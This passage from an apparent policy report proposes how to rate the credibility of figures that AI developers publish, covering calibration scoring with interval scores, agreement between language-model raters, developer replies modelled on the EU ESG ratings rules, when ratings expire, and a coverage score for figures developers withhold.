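This test takes many verified figures to be reliable. A perfectly calibrated rater would average two misses in 20 verified figures, but would have four or more about 13% of the time. Five or more would happen only about 4% of the time, so that many misses would be a reasonable cause for concern.

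Counting misses isn't enough, because a rater could pass by giving absurdly wide bands to nine figures out of ten and absurdly narrow ones to the rest. Statisticians use the interval score to prevent this. For a 90% band, it is

width of the band + 20 × the distance by which the true value misses it,

and a lower score is better. For the 90% GPQA score, the band from 86.9% to 91.3% has a width of 4.4. If the true value turns out to be 89%, the rater scores 4.4. If it turns out to be 85%, the band misses by 1.9 points, and the rater scores 4.4 + 20 × 1.9 = 42.4. A more timid rater who had said 80% to 98% would score 18 either way.

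Over many figures, the narrow bands would score better as long as they didn't miss too often. If one in ten missed by 1.9 points, their average score would be 8.2, well below the timid rater's 18. If four in ten missed by that much, the average would be 19.6, which is worse than the timid rater's. For compute totals, the rater should calculate the score on a logarithmic scale, so that a twofold error adds the same penalty for a small model as for a large one.

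The figures used in these tests should come from the random spot checks, because outsiders mostly verify figures that are easy to check, such as public benchmark scores. A rater could look well calibrated on those and still be badly wrong about safety test results. The rater also has to publish each band before the figure is verified. It has to report how often it gives no band, since otherwise it could protect its record by avoiding hard cases.

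#### Do two raters agree?

Verification steps need a different test, of whether two people who look at the same evidence choose the same step. Naik and colleagues ran this test on their maturity levels, using language models to judge 30 public software projects. 27 of the 30 results stayed the same when the judges reassessed the same evidence, but only 11 of 22 did when the team changed which evidence the judges saw.

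The 27 out of 30 result is less impressive than it looks. In the original assessment, 17 projects got the same level and 12 got none because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files, so two projects picked at random would have had the same outcome about half the time. Given the 11 out of 22 result, two credibility raters with different documents could easily disagree about the same figure, which is a strong reason to publish the evidence file with the rating. Agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right, especially if they are all language models from the same family.

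### Replies, corrections and expiry

Wohnig and colleagues point out that AI evaluations lack the appeals processes that important exams for people have. The ESG regulation doesn't apply to credibility ratings, but it offers a model for them. Its rules apply from July 2, 2026, according to Matheson's *ESG Ratings Regulation Latest Developments*. A provider must notify a company at least two full working days before first publishing a rating of it. The company can ask for the data behind the rating and point out factual errors, but it must not influence the method or the result.

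ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, explained in July that a provider may publish once the two-day notice period has passed, even if the company hasn't replied. Even two days is a long time for AI figures, because people are most interested in a new model on the day of its release. The rater could publish a provisional label of "asserted" or "documented" immediately, and add the band after the developer has had time to respond.

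Developers will mostly use their replies to correct mistakes that made them look bad, as they probably did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The rater should therefore also invite corrections from outsiders, including competitors, and publish both the old and new ratings after each change. Raza and colleagues propose sending unresolved disputes to a separate governing body and logging the outcome.

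A credibility rater would have a conflict of interest if it also advised developers on how to get a better label. The ESG regulation addresses the same conflict by barring rating providers from selling consulting services to investors or the companies they rate.

#### When a rating should expire

Wohnig and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores could lose weight as they get older. This makes sense for a ranking of current models, but a correct score for a fixed version of a model doesn't become less accurate with time. A credibility rating should expire when something relevant changes:

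- the developer updates the model but keeps its name
- the benchmark's maintainers correct its questions or scoring
- someone finds evidence that contradicts the figure
- the rater changes its method.

Benchmark corrections are common enough that a rater needs a standard way to handle them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated published scores on five benchmarks after removing tasks that an automated audit had flagged as faulty. Removing only the tasks with major faults still changed the scores enough to matter for rankings. The paper recommends publishing the corrected score next to the original. A rater should do the same and keep both in the record.

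### Figures that developers don't publish

A credibility rating can only cover published figures, and it might lead developers to publish fewer of them. A developer that expects a low rating for its compute total may decide not to publish the total. Several large developers already withhold theirs.

The rater therefore needs a separate measure of coverage, the share of expected figures that a developer publishes. It would list the figures it expects for every new frontier model, such as the training compute and the results of each test named in the developer's own safety policy. After the release, it would report how many of them the developer had published. Suppose the list has 20 figures. One developer publishes eight, and outsiders successfully re-run all of them. Another publishes 18, and outsiders successfully re-run ten. The first has a perfect re-run rate but only 40% coverage. The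 second has a re-run rate of 56% but 90% coverage, and has given readers more figures and more checked figures. An average credibility rating would rank the first developer higher, which is the wrong order for most readers.

With a published coverage score, a developer that withdraws a figure to avoid a poor rating gets a lower coverage score. It is uncertain whether this would be enough to keep companies publishing. Some might well prefer a missing entry, which they can attribute to trade secrets, to a figure labeled "disputed". The list will also be incomplete, because outsiders don't know about every test a developer runs.

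The rater can give developers less reason to withhold figures by not penalizing honest uncertainty. If a developer publishes a compute total with a range of plus or minus 50% and explains its method, the total should get the same verification step as an equally well-documented one presented as exact. A developer that finds and corrects its own mistake should also be treated more favorably than one whose mistake was found by someone else, and the record should show who found it.
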